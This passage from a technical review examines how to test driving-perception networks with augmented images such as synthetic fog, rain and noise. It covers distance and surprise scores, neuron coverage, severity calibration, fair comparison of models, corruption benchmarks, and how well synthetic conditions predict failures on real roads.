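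Averaged pixel uncertainty failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. U3HS's AUROC of 9.5% means that in about nine out of ten pairs, its average uncertainty was lower on the Indian street than on the familiar German one. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because P2F's average uncertainty was usually higher on the Indian images and lower on A2D2. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging, which discards where in the image the uncertainty lies. They also note that both networks' uncertainty values are designed to pick out small unknown objects, and that neither network had trained on examples of unfamiliar data.

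### Three densities of fog

An unusual image matters for testing only if the model also does worse on it. Schmidt and colleagues compared the Gaussian mixture's AUROC with the mIoU of both networks at three values of $\beta$, the density coefficient in the fog equation.

| β per metre | AUROC in % | mIoU of P2F | mIoU of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
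| 0.02 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Denser fog was easier to detect and lowered mIoU more. The correlation between AUROC and mIoU was −0.93 for P2F and −0.96 for U3HS. With only three data points, however, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.93 in absolute value about a quarter of the time. Schmidt and colleagues give no mIoU for the same images without fog, so it is uncertain how much light fog lowers it.

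Measuring more fog densities would make the correlation more precise, but fog density affects both the score and the IoU. The two would therefore move together even if the score did not indicate which images the model gets wrong. The P2F column is an example, since the Gaussian mixture uses features from U3HS and contains no information about P2F. A better test would hold the density fixed and check whether the images with the most unusual scores also have the lowest IoU.

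Schmidt and colleagues also simulated two sensor faults, using white boxes of 20 sizes, covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the image, and random noise at 50 strengths. The rank correlation between fault strength and AUROC was above 0.99, so the score can rank images by severity, at least for these faults. The experiment didn't measure how much the faults harmed segmentation.

A further test separates how unfamiliar images are to a network from how much they harm its performance. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to images from Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and used average precision (AP) to measure how well each network found the obstacles.

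| Fog | AUROC of the Gaussian mixture in % | AP of U3HS | AP of P2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 55.8 | 66.6 |
| β = 0.005 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 70.3 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| β = 0.02 | 88.2 | 50.1 | 69.6 |

The images became steadily more unusual. U3HS found the obstacles less well in fog, while P2F did slightly better. Fog may have helped P2F by hiding distant background that would otherwise have caused false alarms, though this is a guess. Using the distance score to predict failures would have been roughly right for U3HS but wrong for P2F.

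A distance score is better suited to deciding whether an augmentation has created a new condition, meaning one that the training data lack.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by the share of its code that the tests run. This tells them little about a neural network, because a single image already runs almost all of the code. What the network does depends on its learned weights. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage along with DeepXplore. For a test set $T$ and a network with neurons $N$,

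$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \alpha_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $\alpha_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on image $x$ and $t$ is a threshold. If the clear images activate 700 of a network's 1,000 neurons and their foggy copies activate another 50, adding the copies raises coverage from 70% to 75%. Those 50 neurons may take part in decisions that the clear images never tested, which is the case for using coverage to choose tests, as DeepTest did.

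The number of inputs needed to reach high coverage varies widely. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, through three networks and reached 58%, 76% and 84% coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and reports corner cases found after coverage was complete. Differences in threshold and network probably explain much of the gap. Coverage can't be used to tell a good test set from a poor one once both reach 100%.

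Neuron coverage doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds or whether the response is unusual. Later criteria divide each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and count how many sections the tests reach, or count activations outside that range.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that such counts say little about any single input. They proposed to measure how surprising an input is, by comparing the activations it produces with those from the training data. One version estimates the density $\hat{f}$ of the training activations and defines surprise as $-\log \hat{f}(x)$, much as the Gaussian mixture does. A second version, for classifiers, is a ratio of distances:

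$$DSA(x) = \frac{dist_a}{dist_b}$$

Here $dist_a$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts, and $dist_b$ is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. If $dist_b$ is 8, an input scores 0.25 when $dist_a$ is 2 and 0.75 when $dist_a$ is 6. The higher score suggests that the input lies closer to the boundary between the classes. Ouyang and colleagues later adapted this ratio to detect corner cases in classification. Computing the ratio requires many distance calculations, but Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut the computing time by up to 97% in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*.

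To compute surprise coverage for a whole test set, the programmer divides the range of surprise, up to a chosen limit, into equal sections and calculates the share that contain at least one input. The limit is needed because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would have a high surprise score for an animal classifier, but knowing that the classifier fails on it would not be useful.

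The strongest evidence for surprise in driving perception comes from the Hyundai study that opened this section. Kim and colleagues applied it to a road segmentation network and 2,186 labelled test images. They compared the features of each pixel with those of training pixels of the same class. For pixel features $a$ and a class with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $S_c$, surprise is the Mahalanobis distance

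$$\sqrt{(a - \mu_c)^T S_c^{-1} (a - \mu_c)}$$

which measures distance from the mean relative to how much the class normally varies in that direction. For an unlabelled image, the program uses the predicted class. This gives it an advantage over clustered boxes, because a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. If it labels a pedestrian as road, there are still "road" pixels whose features may look unlike road.

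The more surprising an image was, the lower its IoU tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.46 for lanes, −0.56 for vehicles, −0.61 for road markings and −0.72 for the road surface. The most surprising images contained complex shadows, several vehicles or bright headlights at night. Kim and colleagues then calculated the effect of leaving the least surprising half of the images unlabelled and assuming the model's output for them was right. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, fewer than 5% of the unlabelled images had an IoU below 0.5.

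Unlike the three fog levels, these correlations link surprise to errors image by image. However, they are moderate and come from one company's network. Surprise was less useful for choosing extra training images. Adding 1,675 highly surprising images raised the IoU for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to 0.433, while adding random images raised it to 0.425. With 5,025 images, random selection did slightly better. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be chance.

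### Whether higher coverage means more faults

Test sets with higher coverage don't necessarily find more failures, even though a surprising image is more likely to be a failure, at least in the Hyundai data. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested this on four image datasets and five networks in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They drew test sets of unaltered images and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it contained. They found no correlation for either neuron coverage or surprise coverage.

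Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain why neural networks can't be tested on the assumption, used for ordinary programs, that inputs which run the same code will mostly succeed or fail together. In a neural network, a change to the input that is too small to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A simpler measure, geometric diversity, did correlate with the number of faults. It is the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, which come from VGG-16, a standard image network. Similar images have similar vectors, which span little volume. Computing geometric diversity doesn't require running the network under test.

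Much of the earlier support for coverage came from the finding that it often rises on adversarial images, which an algorithm has altered to cause errors. Augmented street images fall somewhere between natural and adversarial images because they are artificial but usually not optimised to fool the network, so results from neither kind transfer to them directly.

Coverage may still lead testers to failures that other methods miss. Earlier work found that searches guided by coverage uncover fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to increase the error. But when Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) retrained networks on images from the gradient search in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the defects that the coverage search had found remained, so the two searches apparently find different kinds of failure.

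Neural Coverage, a newer criterion introduced in 2023, measures how widely neuron activations vary, but it can fall when a tester adds images. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) give the example of two images that produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding two more images, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger test set finds at least as many failures. They also point out that a test set of rare, difficult inputs may reveal many faults while covering little of what the network does.

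An increase in neuron coverage after augmentation is not a substitute for counting the model's misses. Fog could cause hundreds of misses while activating fewer neurons than clear weather, because it weakens the edges and textures the neurons respond to.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The difference between an unusual input and a wrong output also matters for runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions while the car is driving. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. In their experiments, excellent results at detecting unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor caught the most errors. Models can also fail on familiar inputs, since classifiers often misclassify some of their own training images (*Can we Defend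 Against the Unknown?*, 2024).

A tester can still use these signals to estimate the number of new corner cases with few labels, provided that some of the labeled images are unflagged. Suppose a distance score flags 2,000 of 10,000 foggy images. The tester labels 200 random flagged images and finds a new corner case in 60 of them, or 30%. In a random sample of 200 unflagged images, the tester finds 8, or 4%. The estimated total is 920 new corner cases, with 600 among the flagged images and 320 among the unflagged ones. Counting every flagged image as a new corner case would have given 2,000, and checking only flagged images would have missed about a third of the new corner cases.

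The table shows how each combination of input and output affects the count, for an object that the model handled correctly in the original image and that is still visible in the copy.

| Augmented image | Output | What it means for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | wrong | A new corner case, which a distance score would probably flag. |
| Unusual | correct | Not a new corner case. Counting flagged images instead of failures would make the total too high. |
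| Familiar | wrong | A new corner case, which a distance score would probably miss. Checking only flagged images would make the total too low. |
| Familiar | correct | Not a new corner case. The object still belongs in the denominator of the new-corner-case rate. |

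## Comparing augmentations and models

A fair comparison of two augmentations requires equal severity. If a detector newly misses 900 objects in synthetic fog and 300 in synthetic rain, fog may be harder for it, or the tester may have added thick fog and light rain. To compare two models fairly, testers need to evaluate both on the same objects and the same altered images.

### What equal severity could mean

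Many benchmarks use severity levels from 1 to 5, a convention that comes from ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs for testing image classifiers. The levels rank the strengths of a single alteration, so fog at level 3 and noise at level 3 need not be equally strong. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes photographs from COCO. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

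$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the original and the copy, so a lower PSNR means a larger change. At level 3, the average PSNR was 12.3 for fog and 26.7 for JPEG compression, which correspond to typical changes of about 62 and 12 grey levels per pixel. A higher level can even change the images less. For the elastic transform, which shifts pixels by small random amounts, PSNR was 14.4 at level 1 and 18.7 at level 3.

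Setting every alteration to the same PSNR would not make them equally hard for a detector. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found that a detector kept slightly more of its performance under alterations that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness change every pixel but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise replaces scattered pixels and harms detection far more. Matching contrast does not equalize difficulty either. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial rescue images, includes a smoke haze and a dust haze with nearly equal contrast at level 3, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in one and 6% in the other. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to calibrate new alterations by PSNR and a similar measure before testing any model. At level 5, the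 new alterations were often still harsher than the standard ones.

The severity of an alteration has to be set by a standard independent of the model, and some mismatch between severity and difficulty is necessary. If a tester tuned each alteration until the model failed equally often, the failure rates could not show which alterations are harder for the model.

One such standard is what people can still see. Hu and colleagues set their limits this way, but they tested 13 image classifiers and no detectors. Ratings of image quality are easier to collect, but a picture can look poor while every pedestrian in it is still easy to see. *DistortBench* (2026) reports crowd ratings of this kind, which fall from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5.

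Weather can also be measured in physical units. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) covers rain of up to 200 millimetres an hour and fog with visibility down to 30 metres. An engineer can look up how often such weather occurs, which is impossible for "level 3". But no formula converts millimetres of rain into metres of visibility, so comparing rain with fog still requires a judgement about what people can see or how common each condition is.

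### Several severities instead of one

Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models*, tested most alterations only at level 3, which they found realistic and challenging enough. But a ranking at one level can reverse at another. Michaelis and colleagues tested two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, one trained on ordinary street images and the other on copies repainted in the styles of paintings. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent.

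| β per metre | Visibility | Ordinary training images | Repainted training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | – | 36.4 | 28.5 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 26.2 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 22.5 |

The ordinary model performs better at visibilities down to 300 metres and worse at 150 metres. A test at only one density would have shown which model was better there, but not that the ranking changes with density.

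The shape of the curve matters too. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, detection scores fell roughly in a straight line as fog thickened but changed erratically with rainfall, so results at two rain rates don't reliably predict the result at a third. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows smoother curves for four newer detectors (three YOLO models and RT-DETR), but these curves average over many kinds of alteration. According to *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), testing only part of the visible range can bias the result. Tests over the full range showed a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur.

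### The same objects for every model

The new-corner-case rate is calculated only over objects that a model handled correctly in the original images, so the denominator differs between models. If model A handles 8,500 of 10,000 objects correctly in clear images and model B handles 6,000, A's rate is calculated over 8,500 objects and B's over 6,000. Because B is the weaker model, its 6,000 are mostly easy objects.

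| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in clear images | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Of these, newly wrong in fog | 900 (10.6%) | 480 (8.0%) |
| Correct in clear images for both models | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Of these, newly wrong in fog | 230 (4.0%) | 440 (7.6%) |

On the 5,800 objects that both models handled correctly without fog, B fails in fog almost twice as often as A. B looks more robust when each model's failure rate is computed over all the objects it handled without fog, because most of A's failures are among 2,700 harder objects that B never got right. The shared objects give the fairer comparison, but they leave out those 2,700, so the tester should also report how many objects each model still handles correctly in fog.

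The models must also be tested on the same altered images. If a program draws new random raindrops for each model, some of the difference between the models will come from the drops. *AegisBench* avoids this by deriving every random choice from the image's identifier, the alteration and the level, so anyone can regenerate identical copies.

In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) carefully compare driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. They alter the raw image before any model resizes or crops it. For each scene, they subtract the score on the altered image from the score on the clean one, and they resample 136 whole recordings 5,000 times to get confidence intervals. Each model may submit only one path per scene. Some earlier papers let a model submit several paths and used the correct answer to pick the best. Picking the best of six paths this way added 0.90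 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83-point gap between the best and fifth-best earlier models.

### How often the car will meet the condition

A model that fails badly in a rare condition may still make fewer errors over a year than one that fails slightly in a common condition. If $q_c$ is the share of driving that takes place in condition $c$ and $r_c$ is the new-corner-case rate there, the expected rate over all driving is

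$$R = \sum_c q_c\, r_c$$

In the invented example used for counting, fog had a rate of 10.6% and a brightness change had a rate of 3.5%. Suppose the car meets such fog in 1% of its driving and such brightness in 20%. Fog then contributes 0.11 percentage points to $R$ and brightness contributes 0.70. If we first subtract the 2.8% that came from flicker from each rate, the contributions fall to 0.08 and 0.14, so brightness still causes more new failures.

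Exposure can also settle a comparison in which the curves cross. If a car drove only in clear weather and in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the repainted version of Faster R-CNN would have the better average AP only if more than two-thirds of the driving were in that fog, and few places are that foggy. Averaging AP over conditions is an approximation, since AP is not a simple share of objects.

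The weight for each driving condition depends on the region, the season and the rules for the vehicle. If a system must hand over to the driver in dense fog, the weight for dense fog should be zero, provided the system recognises the fog. An average over all driving hides the danger in rare conditions, so evaluations should also report the rate for each condition.

The main benchmarks don't weight conditions by how often they occur in driving. Michaelis and colleagues average results over 15 image alterations, each at five levels of severity, with equal weight. Three of the 15 are kinds of random noise, so noise counts three times as much as fog.

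### Thirty-two perturbations in segmentation

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared far more perturbations than most driving studies. Their database search returned 2,943 papers, which they ranked by citations and date and read in order until ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 kinds of perturbation in 20 sources.

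The researchers kept 32 perturbations. They excluded rotation, shear, reflection and two generative methods because these often produced images that were no longer valid driving scenes. They also excluded zoom blur, which took 96 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator that produces a new image every 33 milliseconds. To set the severities, they strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last readable level as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This matches severity across perturbations only by how well the researchers themselves could read the scene as a whole.

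For segmentation, they trained SegFormer on three scenes from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated driving dataset, and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the IoU averaged over classes.

| Perturbation | Mean over five severities | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – |
| Sample pairing (blends two regions of the image) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.23 |
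| False colour | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Fog lowered the IoU less than false colour on average, but more at its most severe. With the mildest fog, the IoU was 0.67. Changing the brightness had little effect at any severity. All the test images come from one scene, so perturbations with similar scores could rank differently on another street.

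### The same perturbations in two driving simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues also applied the perturbations to DAVE-2, which they trained to control steering and speed. The model drove ten roads at each of the five severities, or 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, DAVE-2 completed all ten roads in both simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

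| Perturbation | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 96% | 100% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |

Impulse noise was among the most harmful perturbations for segmentation but among the least harmful for driving. Snow hardly affected segmentation but made 35 of the 50 drives in Udacity fail. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Segmentation has to classify every pixel, and noise destroys the fine texture that distinguishes one surface from another. Staying in a lane mainly requires seeing the large edges of the road, which remain visible despite the noise.

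But the experiment can't show that the task is the reason, because almost everything else differs too. SegFormer is a pre-trained transformer, while DAVE-2 is a small network with three convolutional and five fully connected layers. Their images came from different virtual worlds. The scores also measure different things. IoU adds up pixels from separate frames, so a few bad frames barely lower it. In a drive, one steering error changes every later image and can end the test. To isolate the task, a tester could train one network for both tasks on the same images. Testing whether segmentation errors cause crashes would require a car that steers by SegFormer's output.

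The comparison between the two simulators is also confounded, because Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a separate DAVE-2 in each, so the networks' weights, the graphics and the physics all differ. They attribute the larger number of failures in Udacity to its physics, which includes wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. Physics can't be the whole explanation, since contrast and saturation caused more failures in Donkey Car. The two networks probably also learned to rely on different visual cues. Running both networks in both simulators would help separate these causes.

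Small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 96% and 100% is two drives out of 50, and those 50 drives repeat the same ten roads. The paper reports standard deviations of up to 258 for these success rates, which is impossible for percentages between 0 and 100, so it is unclear how much the results varied with severity.

### Retraining without a control

In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained SegFormer for one more pass on a new Virtual KITTI scene altered with the perturbations at maximum severity. They then tested it on the original test scene under the weather conditions Virtual KITTI provides.

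| Weather | IoU before | IoU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.055 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.042 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.038 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.063 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 0.155 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 0.265 |

(The article's text gives 0.78 for clear weather after retraining, but its table gives 0.718.)

The original model was not trained on the new street scene, and the retrained model was trained only on perturbed versions of it. No control model was trained on the same scene without perturbations, so the gains could come from the perturbations, the new scene or the extra training. The improvement in clear weather suggests that the new scene or the extra training helped, since those tests involved no bad weather. If those two factors added 0.055 in every condition, the perturbations would account for about 0.10 in fog and 0.21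 in rain. But the new scene might help more in some conditions than in others, and measuring that would require a control model.

The rain result is the more interesting one because the 32 perturbations include a fog filter but no rain. The fog filter was milder, on average, than the dataset's own fog. Before retraining, SegFormer had a mean IoU of 0.56 with the filter and 0.365 in the dataset's fog.

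DAVE-2 went through a similar test in Udacity. After more training on two new roads with perturbations, its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 64% to 78% in clear weather. Again, no control model was trained on the same roads without perturbations. The car also drove less smoothly in most conditions after retraining. The largest reported gain is from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The table shows only seven failures before retraining, and the article's percentages fit 14 test roads, although it lists 15.

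### Corruption benchmarks from 2019 to 2026

Michaelis and colleagues extended the five-level format to object detection in 2019 with altered versions of three datasets. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where AP fell from 36.4% to 12.2%. They point out that Cityscapes has many small objects.

Their results also show that the choice of measure can determine which model looks more robust. On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3% to 18.2% with a smaller feature extractor and from 41.3% to 23.4% with a larger one. Both lost about 18 points, so they look equally robust when measured by the difference in score. The larger network looks more robust when measured by the ratio, because it kept 57% of its score while the smaller one kept 50%.

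Model rankings also depend on the kind of change tested. Altındiş and colleagues found that single-stage instance segmentation models handled altered images better, while two-stage models, which first find objects and then segment them, did better on unaltered images from other datasets.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, including recent transformers. Its main score is the lowest mIoU or mAP across all alterations at a given level. This score reveals a very poor result that a good average would hide, but it can also reduce the comparison to that one condition. Most detectors had usable scores under most alterations but failed almost completely under a few, such as two kinds of motion blur, so their main scores were all very low. Transformer-based networks generally did better than older convolutional ones. The detectors were tested on everyday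 photographs, while the segmentation tests include Cityscapes.

Ratios remain common in tests of 3D detectors that combine cameras and laser scanners. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the average share of mAP that a detector retains, which it calls the "mean resilience rate". *MambaFusion* (2026) instead reports the relative loss, which is 8.55% for its own detector (from 74.9 to 68.5 mAP). An earlier detector, RoboFusion, loses almost the same share, 8.58%, but scores 4.6 points lower on the altered data. For a car in bad weather, that difference in score matters more than the nearly equal ratios.

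*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests five detectors, trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC. The largest loss was 62.9% of mAP, at night. The paper's robustness index weights the four conditions equally, regardless of how common each is in driving. mAP also weights each class equally, so the 22 trucks in the night images count as much as the 2,000 cars. The clear test images come from a different dataset than the ACDC images, so part of every loss may be due to new cameras and streets.

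### When the ranking changes

Fu and colleagues tested how well scores on clean images predict scores on altered ones. Of the 55 possible pairs among 11 driving models, 17 changed order between clean images and images with synthetic snow. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total, was therefore (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38. The order of two models can also depend on the type of alteration. The planner ReCogDrive-2B scored 90.7 out of 100 on clean images and WAM-Flow scored 90.4, but WAM-Flow led by 0.9 points on blurred images and ReCogDrive-2B led by 2.2 on dimmed ones.

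*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong positive correlation between detectors' clean and altered scores, which seems to contradict this. The two studies cover different tasks, but they also cover different ranges of models. The 61 detectors include small, weak networks and large, strong ones, so their clean scores are far apart. Fu and colleagues compared several planners that were almost tied on clean images, so a small difference in robustness is enough to change their order. An engineer choosing among the leading models is also comparing models with similar clean scores.

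The smallest drop is also a poor basis for choosing a model. Under motion blur, compression and noise, one version of the planner NoRD lost 0.3 points on average, while AutoVLA lost 4.5. But AutoVLA still scored about 85 on those images, compared with about 76 for NoRD.

### Drops and counts

Most of these figures are aggregate drops, which do not give the number of new corner cases.

| Source | What the figure measures | Type |
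|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | AP averaged over alterations and levels | aggregate drop |
| Altındiş and colleagues | AP loss, also relative to a reference model | aggregate drop |
| *SemSegBench & DetecBench* | lowest mIoU or mAP at one level | aggregate score |
| *MambaFusion* | relative loss of mAP | aggregate drop |
| Mahin and colleagues | relative loss of mAP in real bad weather | aggregate drop |
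| Fu and colleagues | difference in planning score on the same scenes | paired, but averaged |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, segmentation | IoU averaged over classes | aggregate drop |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, driving | failed drives out of 50 | count of failures |

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), a benchmark for laser scans, reports how much the rates of different detection errors rise. This is closer to a count of errors, but each rise is still a net change.

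The failed drives are the only new failures in the table, because DAVE-2 had completed every road without perturbations. They are failures to complete a drive rather than to detect objects.

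## Whether failures on augmented images also occur on real roads

A detector that misses a pedestrian in synthetic fog may still detect the same pedestrian in real fog. A model can respond differently to a synthetic image than to a photograph even when the synthetic image looks real, so visual realism, which researchers often use to judge augmentations, doesn't show that a failure will also occur on real roads. Even a failure that occurs on both synthetic and real images may not change the car's path.

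### Judging whether an image looks real

The most direct way to judge how realistic augmented images look is to ask people. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), participants compared pairs of synthetic foggy images and picked the more realistic one. They preferred images made with a new method, Clear2Fog, to images from an older dataset in 93% of 440 comparisons. Both use the same optical model of fog, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to how each estimates distances and the brightness of the fog.

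Ratings also depend on which images people see. Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to rate the realism of rainy street images from 1 to 5, and real photographs scored highest. Images from the team's own method received a 4 or 5 in 61% of ratings, compared with 60% for images from a GAN called TPSeNCE. But the team had first discarded TPSeNCE images with misplaced puddles and similar errors, which favored TPSeNCE. A tester who generates thousands of images with TPSeNCE would get the bad ones too.

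*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three AI models instead of people to judge realism. Six programs added fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear street photographs. The jury accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based program. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult. For most conditions, the jury accepted the best edited images at least as often as real photographs of bad weather. An edited image can't be more real than a photograph, so the jury's verdicts may partly reflect how closely an image fits the usual idea of rain or snow. The editors were given instructions such as "heavy rain with wet road surfaces", while a real rainy street can just look grey.

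Fréchet inception distance (FID) needs no judges. It runs a set of real images and a set of synthetic ones through Inception, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and compares the features that the network computes:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is $(5-8)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 10$.

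A low FID doesn't show that any particular image is a fair test. If an editor erased one distant pedestrian from every picture, the average features would hardly change, but the labels for those pedestrians would all be wrong. FID also responds to every difference between the two sets, so comparing foggy Cityscapes images with photographs of fog in another city measures differences in the city and the camera as well as the fog.

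### Image quality and model behaviour

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested whether 13 measures of image quality track how driving models behave. They used computer-generated copies of real street recordings, so each simulated image had a real counterpart. Two GANs, each saved at three stages of training, made the simulated images look more like photographs. They then compared a vehicle detector's errors on these images with its errors on the real ones, and did the same for a lane-keeping network on a small indoor track.

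The correlation between FID and the prediction error was 0.24 for vehicle detection and 0.64 for lane keeping, but these figures are rough because each appears to rest on only six sets of images. Some measures correlated with the error in the wrong direction. For one of the GANs, images that matched the real ones more closely pixel by pixel had slightly larger detection errors. A task-specific measure did better, using a segmentation network to check only whether the vehicles, or the road for lane keeping, had kept their shape. Its correlation with the error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicle detection and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping.

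*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found a closer link. It used neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a scene from recorded images and render it from new viewpoints, and measured how well a detector's output on the renderings agreed with its output on real images. Agreement correlated clearly with every image measure tested, most strongly with FID and with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a trained network. The link may be closer because these renderings had similar kinds of defects that varied mainly in strength, while different GANs can make different kinds of mistakes. FID may therefore be more useful for choosing between versions of one method than between different methods.

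### The same models in synthetic and real weather

To settle whether failures on augmented images also occur on real roads, a tester can run several models on synthetic and real versions of the same condition, then compare how often each model fails, how the models rank, and which objects each one misses. The synthetic and real results can agree on one of these measures and differ on the others.

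Suppose a detector recognises 100 road signs in clear weather but misses 20 of them in synthetic fog and 20 in real fog. The failure rates are identical. If 16 signs were missed in both, the synthetic test predicted the real failures well. If only 4 were, it did no better than chance, because two random selections of 20 signs out of 100 share 4 on average.

Ruck and colleagues cite earlier work by von Bernuth and others in which synthetic snow and fog harmed object detection about as much as real weather did. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of models. It measures the mIoU of each segmentation model, trained on Cityscapes, on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic alterations, all at level 3, and on real bad-weather images from ACDC. The table shows how well the two sets of scores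 correlate across models.

| Synthetic alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A straight-line fit to models' scores on synthetic snow accounts for 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow (the squared correlation), while the same fit for fog accounts for only 12%. The 15 alterations do not include rain.

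These results are further evidence that how realistic an augmentation looks is a poor guide to how well it predicts scores in real conditions. The synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people, but it predicted the models' scores best. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The synthetic fog in this set is a haze pattern that ignores distance, so its low correlation may not apply to fog made with a depth map. The brightness alteration makes images brighter, which may explain its weak result for night.

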